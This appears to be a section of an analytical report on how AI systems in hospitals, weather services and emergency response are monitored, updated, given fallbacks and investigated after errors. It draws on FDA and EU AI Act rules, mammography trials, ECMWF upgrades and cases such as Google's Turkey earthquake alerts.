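The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test with a 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. At six cancers a week, 85 cancers take about 14 weeks to appear, plus the wait for diagnosis. In that time the AI would miss eight or nine more cancers than it would have before the fall. Detecting a fall to 85% would take about 316 cancers, or about a year.

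Small groups of patients are even harder to monitor. Kelly and colleagues estimate that a fair comparison between the AI and human readers needs 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers in each group. At this service, a group that makes up 5% of the women would take almost ten years to reach 150. Services would have to pool their results nationally to make the comparison sooner.

### A mammogram reader that flagged too many women

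Kelly and colleagues also ran Google's mammogram reader silently at two London screening services between November 2023 and February 2024. After about two weeks they saw that it was recommending far too many recalls, so they raised its threshold.

| Share of women recalled | Service 1 | Service 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AI, original threshold | 11.3% | 12.3% |
| Human first reader, same period | 3.8% | 5.3% |
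| AI, new threshold | 6.7% | 10.0% |
| Human first reader, same period | 4.7% | 4.7% |

The AI still ranked women by risk as well as before, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.98. The problem was the threshold, which the researchers had set using images from around 2016. Since then, the services had changed some of their X-ray machines. In the older data, the AI had recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer Hologic machine and 6.3% of those imaged on an older one. Human readers had also become more selective. Most of this drift therefore built up before the AI was introduced, but a service that had skipped the silent trial would have discovered it when the AI was already affecting patients' care.

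The researchers did not yet know which women had cancer, so they used the recall rate as a stand-in. They aimed to keep the AI's rate no more than 2 percentage points above the first reader's, and the predicted number of cases going to a panel below 2.5 times the usual number. After the change, Service 1 only just met the recall target and Service 2 missed it by more than 3 points, so one adjustment was not enough. A higher threshold also makes the AI miss more cancers, and the recall rate does not show how many.

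### Updates under a change control plan

In the US, a developer generally needs a new FDA authorisation before it makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. That is awkward for AI, which developers may want to retrain every year. A predetermined change control plan lets them get permission for specific future changes as part of an application for the device itself. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out the details, and FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025 with the same three parts:

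- a description of each planned change, limited to a few specific ones that the developer can test
- a protocol for making the changes, covering data, retraining, pass marks and how users will learn of an update
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of each change, and of all of them together

FDA illustrates the boundary with invented devices:

| Device | Allowed under its plan | Needs a new application |
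|---|---|---|
| Alarm for unstable patients in intensive care | Retraining to cut false alarms, if sensitivity stays within a set margin | Predicting instability before it begins |
| Skin-lesion software for primary care | Running on more phones, if their cameras meet a minimum standard | Using thermal cameras, or a version for patients |
| Software that spots misplaced feeding tubes on X-rays | Retraining to raise sensitivity, and adding X-ray machines | Detecting collapsed lungs as well |

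The allowed changes improve or extend the device within its intended use. The developer must also follow the protocol when making them. In another of FDA's examples, a company retrains ventilator software as planned but has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one it had promised, so it needs a new application. The plan should commit the developer not to release a new version that fails its pass marks if the developer cannot resolve the failure.

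FDA also wants developers to compare each new version with both the original and the previous one, because small losses could otherwise add up. If each update were allowed to be 2 percentage points less sensitive than its predecessor, five updates could lower a device's sensitivity from 90% to 80% without any of them failing a test.

Hospitals still have to check updates themselves, since a version that passed the developer's tests may behave differently on local machines. The safest way is to run both versions on the same scans and compare them case by case. Suppose the old version flags 80 of 2,000 scans and the new one flags 85. If only 60 scans are on both lists, the versions disagree about 45 despite their similar totals, and a radiologist can review those 45 in an afternoon.

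After the switch, the hospital should keep the old version running silently for a few weeks so that it can switch back if needed. FDA suggests that developers consider whether users can decline an update and whether there is a plan for restoring the previous version. The hospital should get both answers in the contract. It should also recalculate its control limits after every update, because the old limits were based on the previous version.

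### Models that another company updates

A change control plan assumes that the device's developer decides when the device changes. This may not be true of a product built on a general-purpose language model, because the company that supplies the model can alter it without asking the developer. A chatbot that gave safe advice about chest pain one day could give different advice the next, even though the developer had changed nothing.

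Few such devices exist so far. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no medical device on the US market used generative AI in a regulated way. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) points to one exception, UpDoc, which FDA cleared in December 2025 for a narrow function under a clinician's supervision. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get AI devices authorised, reports that FDA asks in its discussion paper how to handle changes that the model's supplier makes, and suggests repeating the original benchmark tests on any modified device.

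A device developer can protect itself by paying for a fixed version of the model and requiring the supplier to give notice of changes. Suppliers eventually retire old versions, so the developer will still need a replacement, but it will have time to test one. Innolitics has also proposed running a fixed set of test cases every night. Because the cases stay the same, a change in the score cannot come from a change in patients. Language model outputs vary from run to run, though, so the developer first has to measure how much the score varies when nothing has changed. The nightly test will also miss any fault that its cases do not cover.

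The confidential files that FDA has suggested for model suppliers could include a commitment to give notice of updates. Submitting these files would be voluntary, though, and a supplier whose main customers are outside medicine may see little reason to do so.

According to Innolitics, FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a generative AI device goes on sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly supports this, and it would save its clients money. It argues that a study before launch tests one version on one group of patients, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. The argument is good for errors that users notice quickly, such as a garbled summary, but much weaker for missed diagnoses. The mammogram service above would need more than three months to detect a large fall in sensitivity, and the evidence would come from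 patients harmed in the meantime.

### New versions of weather models

Monitoring is easier for weather services because they can score each forecast within days. Some weeks are harder to forecast than others, so services should compare the AI's scores with another model's over the same days. If only the AI scores badly, it probably has a fault, but if both do, the weather may just have been hard to forecast.

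ECMWF also publishes lists of its models' faults. *Known AIFS ENS forecasting issues* warns that, more than ten days ahead, the AI ensemble can produce physically impossible patterns of pressure and temperature, especially under high ground such as the Andes. ECMWF greys out old entries instead of deleting them, because they still matter to anyone who studies past forecasts. ECMWF's webinar *ML for forecasters 2* (2025) also covered known issues. A hospital could reasonably ask its suppliers for the same kind of list.

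Before the upgrade of 12 May 2026, ECMWF released test forecasts from the new AI models and asked users to report any problems. It considered the forecasts representative from 14 April onwards. In a reply on its user forum, under *IFS Cycle 50r1 and AIFS v2*, ECMWF confirmed that it had dropped snow depth, a planned new output, because of difficulties with it.

Trial runs like these also test what happens after a forecast is made. For example, the upgrade changed some file names from upper case to lower case. A flood-warning program that looked for the old names could have stopped receiving forecasts even though the forecasts had improved.

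ECMWF could not simply have restored the old AI models on their own, because it upgraded its physics-based model on the same day and the old AI models did worse on the new analyses. It also stopped running four experimental AI models that day, including GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, so any forecaster who used ECMWF's runs of them as a second opinion needed another source.

### Why the physics-based fallback is weaker than it looks

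If an AI weather model fails, forecasters can turn to the physics-based one. This works well for faults in the AI itself, such as a bad retraining or a software crash, but badly for faults in the data, because both models start from the same analysis, as ECMWF's *50r1 AIFSv2 data seminar* shows.

If bad satellite data lead the analysis to put a storm 100 km too far west, both models will start with that error, and a forecaster who sees them agree may become more confident in it. If the analysis does not arrive at all, neither model can start normally.

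The physics-based model also has faults. ECMWF made an emergency fix to the soil moisture in its standard physics-based forecasts on 14 May 2025, and later apologised for not telling users sooner.

A forecast from another centre, such as NOAA, is a more independent fallback because each centre makes its own analysis, but the centres share many observations. Forecasters should therefore also compare the first hours of a forecast with readings from weather stations and buoys. The county's flood tool has the same weakness. If the river washes away the gauge, the AI and the duty manager both lose its readings, so the fallback has to include a second gauge or someone who can go and look at the water.

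### Fallback in hospitals and dispatch centres

Hospitals usually fall back on people and paper. Kelly and colleagues found that eight of the nine UK screening services they interviewed used paper to move cases between readers. Staff considered it an important safeguard against sending out the wrong result. AI cannot read a worksheet in a tray, so a service that adopts it has a reason to go fully digital, which would remove that safeguard. The service should at least keep a printable list of which patients are waiting for which reading.

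Finding enough readers is the harder problem. In a simulation by Kelly and colleagues, using AI as the second reader cut the number of human readings before any panel review from 249,916 to 133,943. If a service reduced its staff to match and then had to switch the AI off, it would need 87% more human readings. During an outage of a day or two, the images can wait, since a human first reading took about two days anyway. If the AI is faulty and may be off for months, the service needs an agreement with other hospitals or a supply of part-time readers.

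Dispatch centres cannot let calls wait, so they need printed question cards, paper incident forms, a wall map and a written rule for ranking calls by hand when the software fails. Most emergency AI products depend on a constant internet connection, so they are most likely to fail during the storms that bring the most calls. Suppose ten call handlers need four minutes for each call with the software and five without it. If the software fails, their capacity falls from 150 calls an hour to 120. If 140 people call every hour, the queue then grows by 20 an hour.

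A centre can measure its own figures by working whole shifts, including busy ones, without the AI. Regular practice also matters because people can lose skills they no longer use, and new staff may never have worked without the AI.

Staff also need written triggers, because people under pressure tend to hope that a problem will fix itself. For the screening service with 1,000 scans a week, they might look like this:

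| What happens | What staff do |
|---|---|
| The AI returns no result for more than 2% of a day's scans | Human second readers take those scans while IT staff look for the cause |
| The weekly flag rate is below 2.1% or above 5.9% | A senior radiologist reviews a sample of scans within two days |
| That review finds a fault, or cannot explain the change | Switch the AI off |
| The supplier changes the version without notice | Switch the AI off until a silent comparison is complete |
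| The AI attaches a result to the wrong woman | Switch the AI off at once and report the error |

Triggers can be too sensitive. In the MASAI trial, radiologists with AI found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women screened than radiologists without it. If this service gained as much from its AI, each needless week without it would delay finding one or two cancers. This is a reason to investigate an unusual flag rate before acting on it, but not to delay when results are going to the wrong patients.

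Whoever is on duty should be able to switch the AI off without asking permission. Turning it back on should need the agreement of somebody who has seen evidence that the fault is gone.

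## Reporting, investigating and correcting errors

After staff switch off a faulty AI system, someone has to find out what went wrong, tell the people affected and check the repair. Medical device law sets out who must report an error and by when. Weather services have no such duty to report a bad forecast, and the rules for emergency software depend on the country and on whether the software counts as a medical device.

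### Following one error through a hospital

Suppose a US screening service reads 1,000 mammograms a week, and its AI starts attaching about one in 500 results to the wrong woman. Ten weeks later, a radiologist sees an obvious tumour on a scan with the lowest possible risk score and switches the AI off. By then, about 20 of 10,000 women have another woman's result.

Before the supplier restarts or updates anything, staff should copy the images, the AI's results, the software version and settings, and the log that links each result to a patient, because a restart may remove both the fault and the evidence of it. The service can use a good log to find the 20 women and have a radiologist reread their scans, but without one it has to check all 10,000. Hospitals have similar trouble with implants. ICIJ's *US government audit identifies challenges in FDA's monitoring of medical devices* reports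 that poor use of device identifiers makes it harder to protect patients who need a recalled implant removed.

The service should tell the 20 women what happened, whether they need another scan and whom to phone. Women whose second reading is clear should hear about the mistake too, because the wrong result may still be in their records elsewhere.

When the supplier sends a corrected version, the service should rerun the 20 known cases and test many new ones. By the 3 / n rule, the corrected version must process about 1,500 scans without a mix-up to show that its error rate is below the old rate of one in 500. That would take about a week and a half of silent running.

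### Who has to report, and by when

The US deadlines below come from FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*, and the EU deadlines come from the Medical Device Regulation and Article 73 of the AI Act. Deadlines in both generally run from the day the reporter becomes aware of the event.

| Who reports | Event | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| US manufacturer | Death, serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause either if it happened again | FDA | 30 days |
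| US manufacturer | Event that needs action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health | FDA | 5 working days |
| US hospital | Death | FDA and the manufacturer | 10 working days |
| US hospital | Serious injury | The manufacturer | 10 working days |
| EU device manufacturer | Serious incident | National authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a serious public health threat |
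| EU developer of other high-risk AI | Serious incident | National authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |

A US hospital has no legal duty to report a malfunction that hurt nobody. If the radiologist had caught the mix-up on the first day, the hospital would not have had to tell anyone outside. It should still phone the manufacturer, because other hospitals may be running the same version. If the malfunction is dangerous enough, the call also starts the manufacturer's 30-day reporting period, since FDA's *Attachment C* specifies that the information can come from any source.

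The manufacturer may then have to recall the product. For software, a recall may be only an update or a warning. RAPS's *Postmarket Requirements for Medical Devices* explains that users do not necessarily have to stop using a recalled device or send it back. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that companies had recalled 43 of 903 AI devices by August 2024, half of the recalled devices within 458 days of authorisation. Twelve of the 43 had problems with how people used them, and 11 had software problems. In Europe, manufacturers must announce corrective actions in field safety notices, which national authorities publish. Ren and colleagues found 179 of these notices, for 39 of the devices.

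The AI Act will add a reporting duty for high-risk systems. It defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights (DLA Piper, 2025). If dispatch software ranks a heart attack as a minor call, the error could meet this definition even though a person sent the ambulance late. For medical devices, which already have their own reporting rules, the Act requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights (Taylor Wessing, 2025).

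The European Commission's draft guidance gives deployers 24 hours to tell the developer about a serious incident. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* explains that if the developer does not answer within that time, the deployer takes over the developer's duties. Until the authorities know about the incident, the developer must not alter the system in a way that could affect the search for causes. An ambulance service can still switch the software off, but a supplier that patches it without keeping a copy of the faulty version could destroy the evidence.

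The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template* gives August 2026 as the starting date for the reporting duty, but the Commission wrote that before the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The duty covers only those systems, so in practice it will probably start when the rules do.

### Why a report does not prove that the AI caused harm

FDA receives more than two million medical device reports a year and has long published them in its MAUDE database. In March 2026 it launched a replacement, AEMS, which it planned to extend to devices by the end of May. The new system publishes reports faster and makes them easier to search, but companies' reporting duties stay the same. Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) warns that more outsiders may misread the data.

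Companies must report events that a device "may have" caused, often before anyone has investigated, so a report is not an admission of fault. FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* cautions against using the reports to compare devices or calculate rates, because many events go unreported and the database does not record how often people use each device.

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 reports on AI devices from 2010 to 2023. Two products, a system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 63% of them. Their manufacturers may just have been more diligent about reporting, so this share does not show that the two products were the worst. Both reports classified as deaths concerned the glucose monitor, and neither family blamed the device. In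 another report, a heart test had wrongly given a patient the all-clear, but the manufacturer traced the error to a human analyst. None of the reports gave the event's location, and 73% did not show whether the reporter was a health professional.

A fault in an AI medical device may lie outside its algorithm. In a study of 266 safety events with AI devices, 82% involved problems in getting data to the AI, and 11% involved the device itself, including its algorithms, according to Macquarie University's *AI enabled medical devices raise safety concerns*. Patients were harmed in 16% of the events, and human factors played a larger part in those. An investigator who examines only the model will miss most of these causes.

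The database is also unlikely to capture some of the most serious AI errors. Babic and colleagues describe a device that predicts an 80% chance of disease for each of 100 patients, of whom only 30 have it. The device is badly calibrated, but nobody could tell this from a single case. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found lower rates of adverse events and recalls for AI devices than for other devices cleared through the 510(k) route. These lower rates are only weak evidence that AI devices are safer if users seldom notice the errors.

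### How many errors go unreported

Nobody knows what share of AI errors reaches a regulator. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* found that, across surveys of health professionals, about 45% had encountered harm or a problem involving a medical device of any kind, and about 17% had ever reported one. The surveys varied widely, and the two figures come from different sets of studies, so they cannot be combined into a reporting rate. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* lists some of the reasons staff do not report events: they do not connect the event with the device, do not know how to report it, or work where reporting is uncommon. The first reason is likely to matter most for AI, because a missed tumour looks the same whether a person or a program missed it.

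Many reports are also late. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* describes a study of 4.4 million reports from manufacturers on all kinds of medical device. Manufacturers sent 71% within the 30-day limit and 9.1% more than six months after learning of the event. About 600,000 reports were definitely late, including 1,004 reports of deaths. The press release gives a total of over 1.2 million that missed the deadline, but more than half of those had missing or invalid dates.

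### Reuters' investigation of AI in surgery

*As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (Tuoi Tre News, 2026) reprints a February 2026 Reuters investigation that used FDA reports. Its main case is the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in TruDi's first three years or so on the market. Its seller, Acclarent, added machine learning in 2021. FDA has since received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events, with injuries to at least 10 people. One surgeon reportedly punctured the base of a patient's skull, and two patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery.

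Reports rose from about 3 a year to about 25. This is a good reason to investigate, but if surgeons were using TruDi nine times as often, the rate per operation would hardly have changed. Publicity can also prompt reports, and FDA sometimes receives several about one event.

The AI's role is also unclear. Most of the injury reports allege that TruDi gave surgeons the wrong location for their instruments. Acclarent said the machine learning identified parts of the anatomy and calculated the shortest path between two points. These functions may be separate from instrument tracking. An investigator would need each patient's scan, the recorded instrument positions and the software version to determine whether the AI contributed to the injury.

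Both stroke patients are suing. One suit alleges that Acclarent aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new features, a claim Reuters could not verify. Acclarent denies the allegations. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says that the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong, and that there is "no credible evidence" of a causal connection. Integra is right about what the reports can show, but both it and the patients have an interest in the answer, so neither side's account can replace an independent examination of the records.

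Reuters found 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 on devices in FDA's list of AI products. At least 115 of these reports mentioned software, algorithms or programming. At least 16 claimed that Medtronic's heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that its device had missed only one event, and that no patient came to harm. It attributed some of the others to data display problems but would not fully explain each case. Another report alleged that Sonio Detect, which analyses prenatal ultrasound scans, had mislabelled parts of the fetus. Its owner, Samsung Medison, replied that the report did not indicate a safety issue and that FDA had not asked for any action.

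### Failed forecasts and a map with invented towns

Weather services do not have to report failed forecasts to a regulator, but they can hardly hide them, because everyone can see the weather. ECMWF keeps a public catalogue of severe events in which it compares its forecasts with what happened. After some major disasters, the US National Weather Service carries out a service assessment, which also covers how people responded to its warnings. Its assessment of the 2011 tornado that killed about 160 people in Joplin, Missouri, found that most of the residents interviewed had not taken shelter at the first warning, a problem that a better forecasting model alone would not have fixed.

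Reviewers can look for the cause of a bad forecast by rerunning it with different starting data or a different model. If an AI model misses a storm when started from ECMWF's analysis but predicts it when started from NOAA's, the error probably came from the starting data. If it misses the storm from both but a physics-based model predicts it, the fault is more likely to be in the AI model. An AI forecast takes only minutes to rerun, so a service can try dozens of variations, as long as it has kept the analyses and the version of the model that made the forecast. It also has to test any fix on ordinary days, because a model adjusted to predict one missed snowstorm may start predicting snowstorms that don't happen.

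Errors can also arise after the forecast is finished. In January 2026 the National Weather Service's office in Missoula, Montana, posted a wind forecast for Saturday the 3rd on a map that AI had helped to make. Mellen (2026), in *‘Whata Bod’*, reported for the Washington Post that the map showed places in Idaho that do not exist, called "Orangeotild" and "Whata Bod". The office deleted the post on Monday, the day the newspaper asked about it, when the forecast was already out of date. It also posted a corrected map, which still looked AI-generated, according to Gizmodo's *NWS AI-Generated Weather Predictions Are Making Up New Towns*.

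The agency said the office had used AI only for the base map, and that the map "inadvertently displayed illegible city names". In fact the names were legible but wrong. The agency added that staff do not commonly use AI for public material, but that no rule forbids it (beSpacific's *‘Whata Bod’*). The mistake probably harmed nobody, but a resident looking for a real town on a tornado map could lose time. Comparing every place name with an official list before publication would catch this kind of error. A correction should specify what was wrong, because people who saw the first map may not notice that a new one has replaced it.

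### Cancelling a false alert and keeping a record

On 13 January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly sent phones a warning of an incoming ballistic missile. AI played no part. The agency cancelled the alert within minutes, which stopped it from reaching more phones, but without notifying anyone that it was false. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction, partly because it had not prepared one. The county with the flood tool should therefore write its correction in advance and send it through every channel that carried the warning. The correction should say which warning was wrong and whether people can go home.

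The county should hold an after-action review even if nobody was hurt. The staff involved compare what the plan required with what they did, work out why the two differed, and assign each change to someone with a deadline. They can then repeat the event as a drill to see whether the changes work.

Investigating a flood-warning error requires a log of the gauge readings, the rainfall forecast, the software version, the threshold, the tool's probability, the time it appeared on the manager's screen and what the manager did next. The systems' clocks have to agree. If two of them are five minutes apart, nobody can tell whether the manager ignored a warning or had not yet received it. The county should keep a copy of the log outside the flood zone. The AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months, but a lawsuit or public inquiry can easily start later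 than that.

### Google's earthquake alerts in Turkey

Google's Android Earthquake Alerts system uses the motion sensors in people's phones. When many phones in an area detect shaking, it estimates the size of the earthquake and warns users the shaking has not yet reached. TRT World's *Google admits its earthquake alert system failed to warn millions* describes two levels of alert. "Take Action" sounds a loud alarm for dangerous shaking, while "Be Aware" is a quieter notice for light shaking. Whether or not the algorithm used machine learning, it decided automatically whom to warn, and nobody had time to check its decisions.

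A magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck south-eastern Turkey before dawn on 6 February 2023, and another large one followed around midday. Together they killed more than 55,000 people. Google's loud alarm could have reached about ten million people within 98 miles of the first epicentre, giving some of them up to 35 seconds' warning, according to BBC News' *Google failed to warn 10 million of Turkey earthquake severity*. Google sent 469 of these alarms. Half a million people got a quieter notice, which would not have woken them. For the second earthquake, Google sent 8,158 loud alarms and almost four million quieter notices, heise online's *Google* reports.

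The system had estimated the first earthquake's magnitude at 4.5 to 4.9, according to Geographical. A magnitude 7.8 earthquake releases at least 20,000 times as much energy as an earthquake in that range. Nobody can say how many people a correct alert would have saved, because those nearest the epicentre would have had the least warning, and many were asleep in buildings that collapsed.

The failure took a long time to become public. In 2023 Google said that the system had "performed well" and had sent millions of alerts, but BBC reporters who visited three cities and spoke to hundreds of people found nobody who had received a warning before the first earthquake (PreventionWeb's *Google alert failed to warn people of Turkey earthquake*). Google's researchers later described the limitations of the detection algorithms in the journal *Science*, and the BBC reported the failure in July 2025,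 almost two and a half years after the earthquake. Comparing the number of loud alarms with the number of phones in the area could have revealed the failure within days. Scientists criticised the delay, during which other countries were relying on the system.

Eastern Eye reports that Google changed the algorithm and simulated the earthquake again. This check is necessary but weak, because the developers already knew the right answer. A stronger check would also test the algorithm on large earthquakes that were not used to fix it, and on months of ordinary phone data to count false alarms.

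### Whether AI needs an independent investigator

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates serious air accidents in the US, rather than the airline, the manufacturer or the aviation regulator. Under international rules, the purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. Investigators can examine the wreckage and the flight recorders, and they publish what they find. The board can recommend changes but cannot impose them, and US law keeps its conclusions out of lawsuits for damages. Pilots and controllers can also report near misses confidentially to NASA.

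Medicine has reporting duties, but the manufacturer usually investigates. Weather services mostly review their own work, although outsiders can check it against public observations. Google investigated its own alerts using data that only it held, and it did not have to tell a regulator.

The Turkish case is a strong argument for an outside body, because such a body could have demanded the alert counts in 2023. The FDA is not fully independent either, because an investigation may cast doubt on its own decision to authorise a device. It may also lack the staff to investigate. Reuters reports that about 15 of the 40 people in its main unit for assessing medical AI left in early 2025. Babic and colleagues want independent investigations of deaths and serious injuries before companies file their reports. An investigator that worked across companies could also notice the same fault in several products.

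The NTSB has shown that accident investigation can work for AI. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The board found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian. The safety driver had been looking at a phone, and Uber had supervised its drivers poorly. An inquiry limited to either the software or the driver would have missed part of the cause.

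There are good arguments against a single AI accident board. Air accidents are rare and obvious, but when an AI that reads mammograms misses too many cancers, the failures appear only in statistics, so regular monitoring would find them sooner. Few people could competently investigate both surgical devices and flood models. Companies may resist handing over trade secrets, and a developer might retire a model before a year-long inquiry ends. Keeping the findings out of court encourages witnesses to speak openly, but can make it harder for injured patients to prove their case.

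A board could probably manage the number of cases involving AI devices. FDA's two million reports a year would overwhelm any board, but Reuters found only 115 reports of software problems in AI devices from a period of almost five years. A board could investigate the few that involved serious harm and request the records for a sample of the rest to check how many the manufacturers had explained correctly.

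Adding AI specialists to bodies that already understand each field would probably be better than creating one board for everything. England has had a national body for investigating patient safety since 2017, modelled partly on aviation. The US has no federal equivalent for medicine, and most countries have no obvious investigator for public alert systems run by private companies. Investigators will need the legal power to obtain logs and old software versions, because without them even a skilled investigator could do little more than read the company's own account.

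## How public and private deployers differ

A public hospital and a private one that buy the same AI software for reading mammograms must follow the same device law. The public hospital may also have to publish a description of the software, answer citizens' questions about it and admit government auditors, while the private one answers mainly to patients, insurers and courts. These differences affect how much outsiders can learn about an AI system, but it is less clear that they make the system safer.

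### US federal agencies and memorandum M-25-21

The main US rules for public deployers come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president. Its memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. The memorandum applies to veterans' hospitals and the National Weather Service, but not to private hospitals, states or counties.

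AI is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions that significantly affect matters such as health or public safety. It can be high-impact even when a person oversees the decision. Agencies must presume that some uses are high-impact, including diagnosis, treatment and the safety-critical functions of emergency services.

Weather forecasting is not on that list, so its status depends on the general definition. A forecaster who weighs six models before issuing a warning could reasonably argue that no single model is a principal basis for the warning. That argument would be much weaker for software that issued warnings by itself.

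For each high-impact use, an agency must:

1. test the system before deployment, with realistic outcomes in mind
2. write an impact assessment, which a colleague outside the development team reviews and the official who accepts the risk signs
3. monitor performance and harm
4. train the people who operate the system
5. provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe
6. offer the people affected a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate
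7. give users and the public a way to comment, where appropriate

Agencies often cannot see a supplier's code or data. They can still test the system by running their own cases through it and recording the results, or by giving the cases to the supplier and asking for the results. Running the cases themselves is better, because a supplier that has seen the cases can tune its product to them. Any hospital or county could do the same.

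Small, short pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer approves them. The officer can also waive a practice if following it would increase the overall risk or seriously obstruct critical work. The agency must review each waiver annually and publish a summary of it. The memorandum creates no rights for the public, so a patient could not rely on it in court.

An agency's own policy may have looser exceptions. Wilkinson (2026), in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, reports that the Department of Homeland Security now lets its chief AI officer waive any requirement in its AI directive, including its bans on certain uses. The department includes the Coast Guard and the federal disaster agency, FEMA. Waivers must still be consistent with government-wide policy, so M-25-21's conditions should still apply to high-impact systems. Critics object that the directive does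 not require independent review, public notice or an expiry date for waivers.

### Compliance since the April 2026 deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to adopt the minimum practices or stop using the AI. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts 445 high-impact uses in agencies' 2025 inventories. More than 85% of those already deployed lacked some of the required information about safeguards.

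The share is probably lower now. The Department of Veterans Affairs has the most high-impact uses, 215 according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government*. Around the risk management deadline, it filled in the nine compliance fields for the 90 uses it had deployed, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. These include software that helps review colonoscopies and breast exams. The department also withdrew four other uses. The health and commerce departments had not posted updates when FedScoop checked.

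Agencies fill in these fields themselves, so a completed field does not show that a test was good, and an agency may have tested a system but left the field blank. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an unofficial tabulation, found no statement about pre-deployment testing for 318 of the 445 uses. Many of those systems were not yet in service.

Agencies can also avoid the practices by deciding that a use is not high-impact. The Department of Health and Human Services put two of its nearly 450 AI uses in the category, compared with 59% at Veterans Affairs, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’* Some of the gap is expected, because Veterans Affairs runs a large hospital system while Health and Human Services mostly funds, regulates and researches. The Department of Commerce, which includes the National Weather Service, left the category out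 of its 2025 inventory.

Agencies across the government initially presumed that another 110 uses were high-impact, then decided they were not. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that many reasoned that the AI was not a principal basis for a decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's AI policies, thinks it would be easier to judge whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. Her test would stop agencies from exempting AI that influences a decision without being its principal basis, but it would also cover software with very little influence, so it would need to set a minimum level of influence.

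Labelling a working tool a "pilot" can have the same effect, because nobody then has to show that it meets the minimum practices. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) describes a Coast Guard tool for spotting people in distress in the water, which the department's earlier inventory listed as a pilot although it had been operational since September 2024. The Coast Guard has since retired the tool. Homeland Security completed most of its safeguard entries only in July 2026.

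### The AI Act's rights assessment

In the EU, Article 27 of the AI Act will require public bodies, and private organisations that provide public services, to assess how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty covers most of the uses on the Annex III list, whose rules now start in December 2027.

The assessment has to describe how and how often the deployer will use the system, whom it could affect and how it could harm them. It must also explain who will oversee the system, what the deployer will do if something goes wrong and how people can complain. The deployer then notifies a national authority of the results. Public authorities must also register their use of most listed systems in an EU database.

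The duty depends on the service as well as who owns the organisation. A private ambulance company that answers emergency calls for a city would probably have to do the assessment, just as the city would. A hospital would not have to do one for software that reads mammograms, because that software is high-risk under product law rather than Annex III.

A rights assessment can uncover problems that an accuracy score doesn't show. For example, software that ranks emergency calls might work well on average but give lower priority to callers whose speech is slurred by a stroke. Article 27 sets no pass mark for the assessment, and the authority does not have to approve it before the deployer switches the system on.

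### Safety standards in England's health service

England's National Health Service (NHS) has two mandatory safety standards for digital technology. DCB0129 requires the manufacturer to write a safety case for its product, and DCB0160 requires each organisation that deploys the product to write another for its own setting. An AI system that reads mammograms at 20 hospital trusts therefore needs one safety case from its manufacturer and one from each trust. Clinical safety officers, who are clinicians trained in digital safety, must carry out the assessments.

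Nobody monitors compliance centrally, so Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues, in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations in early 2025. The 147 organisations that supplied enough data reported 9,292 deployments of digital health technologies, of which 17.3% were fully assured, meaning that they had both safety cases. At the median organisation, the share was 25.6%, which Cockburn mistakenly cites as the share for the whole NHS.

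The median hospital's assurance rate can differ from the share of all technologies that are fully assured. Suppose three hospitals use 4, 10 and 100 technologies, of which 3, 3 and 10 are fully assured. Their rates are 75%, 30% and 10%, so the median is 30%. But only 16 of the 114 technologies, or 14%, are fully assured, because the largest hospital has the lowest rate.

Neither figure is specific to AI, because the standards also cover ordinary software such as patient records. The study also counted documents without judging their quality. Some safety cases might be templates with the hospital's name added, and some systems without a safety case might have run for years without trouble. Organisations also interpreted the standards differently, with some trusts reporting three technologies and others more than 1,000.

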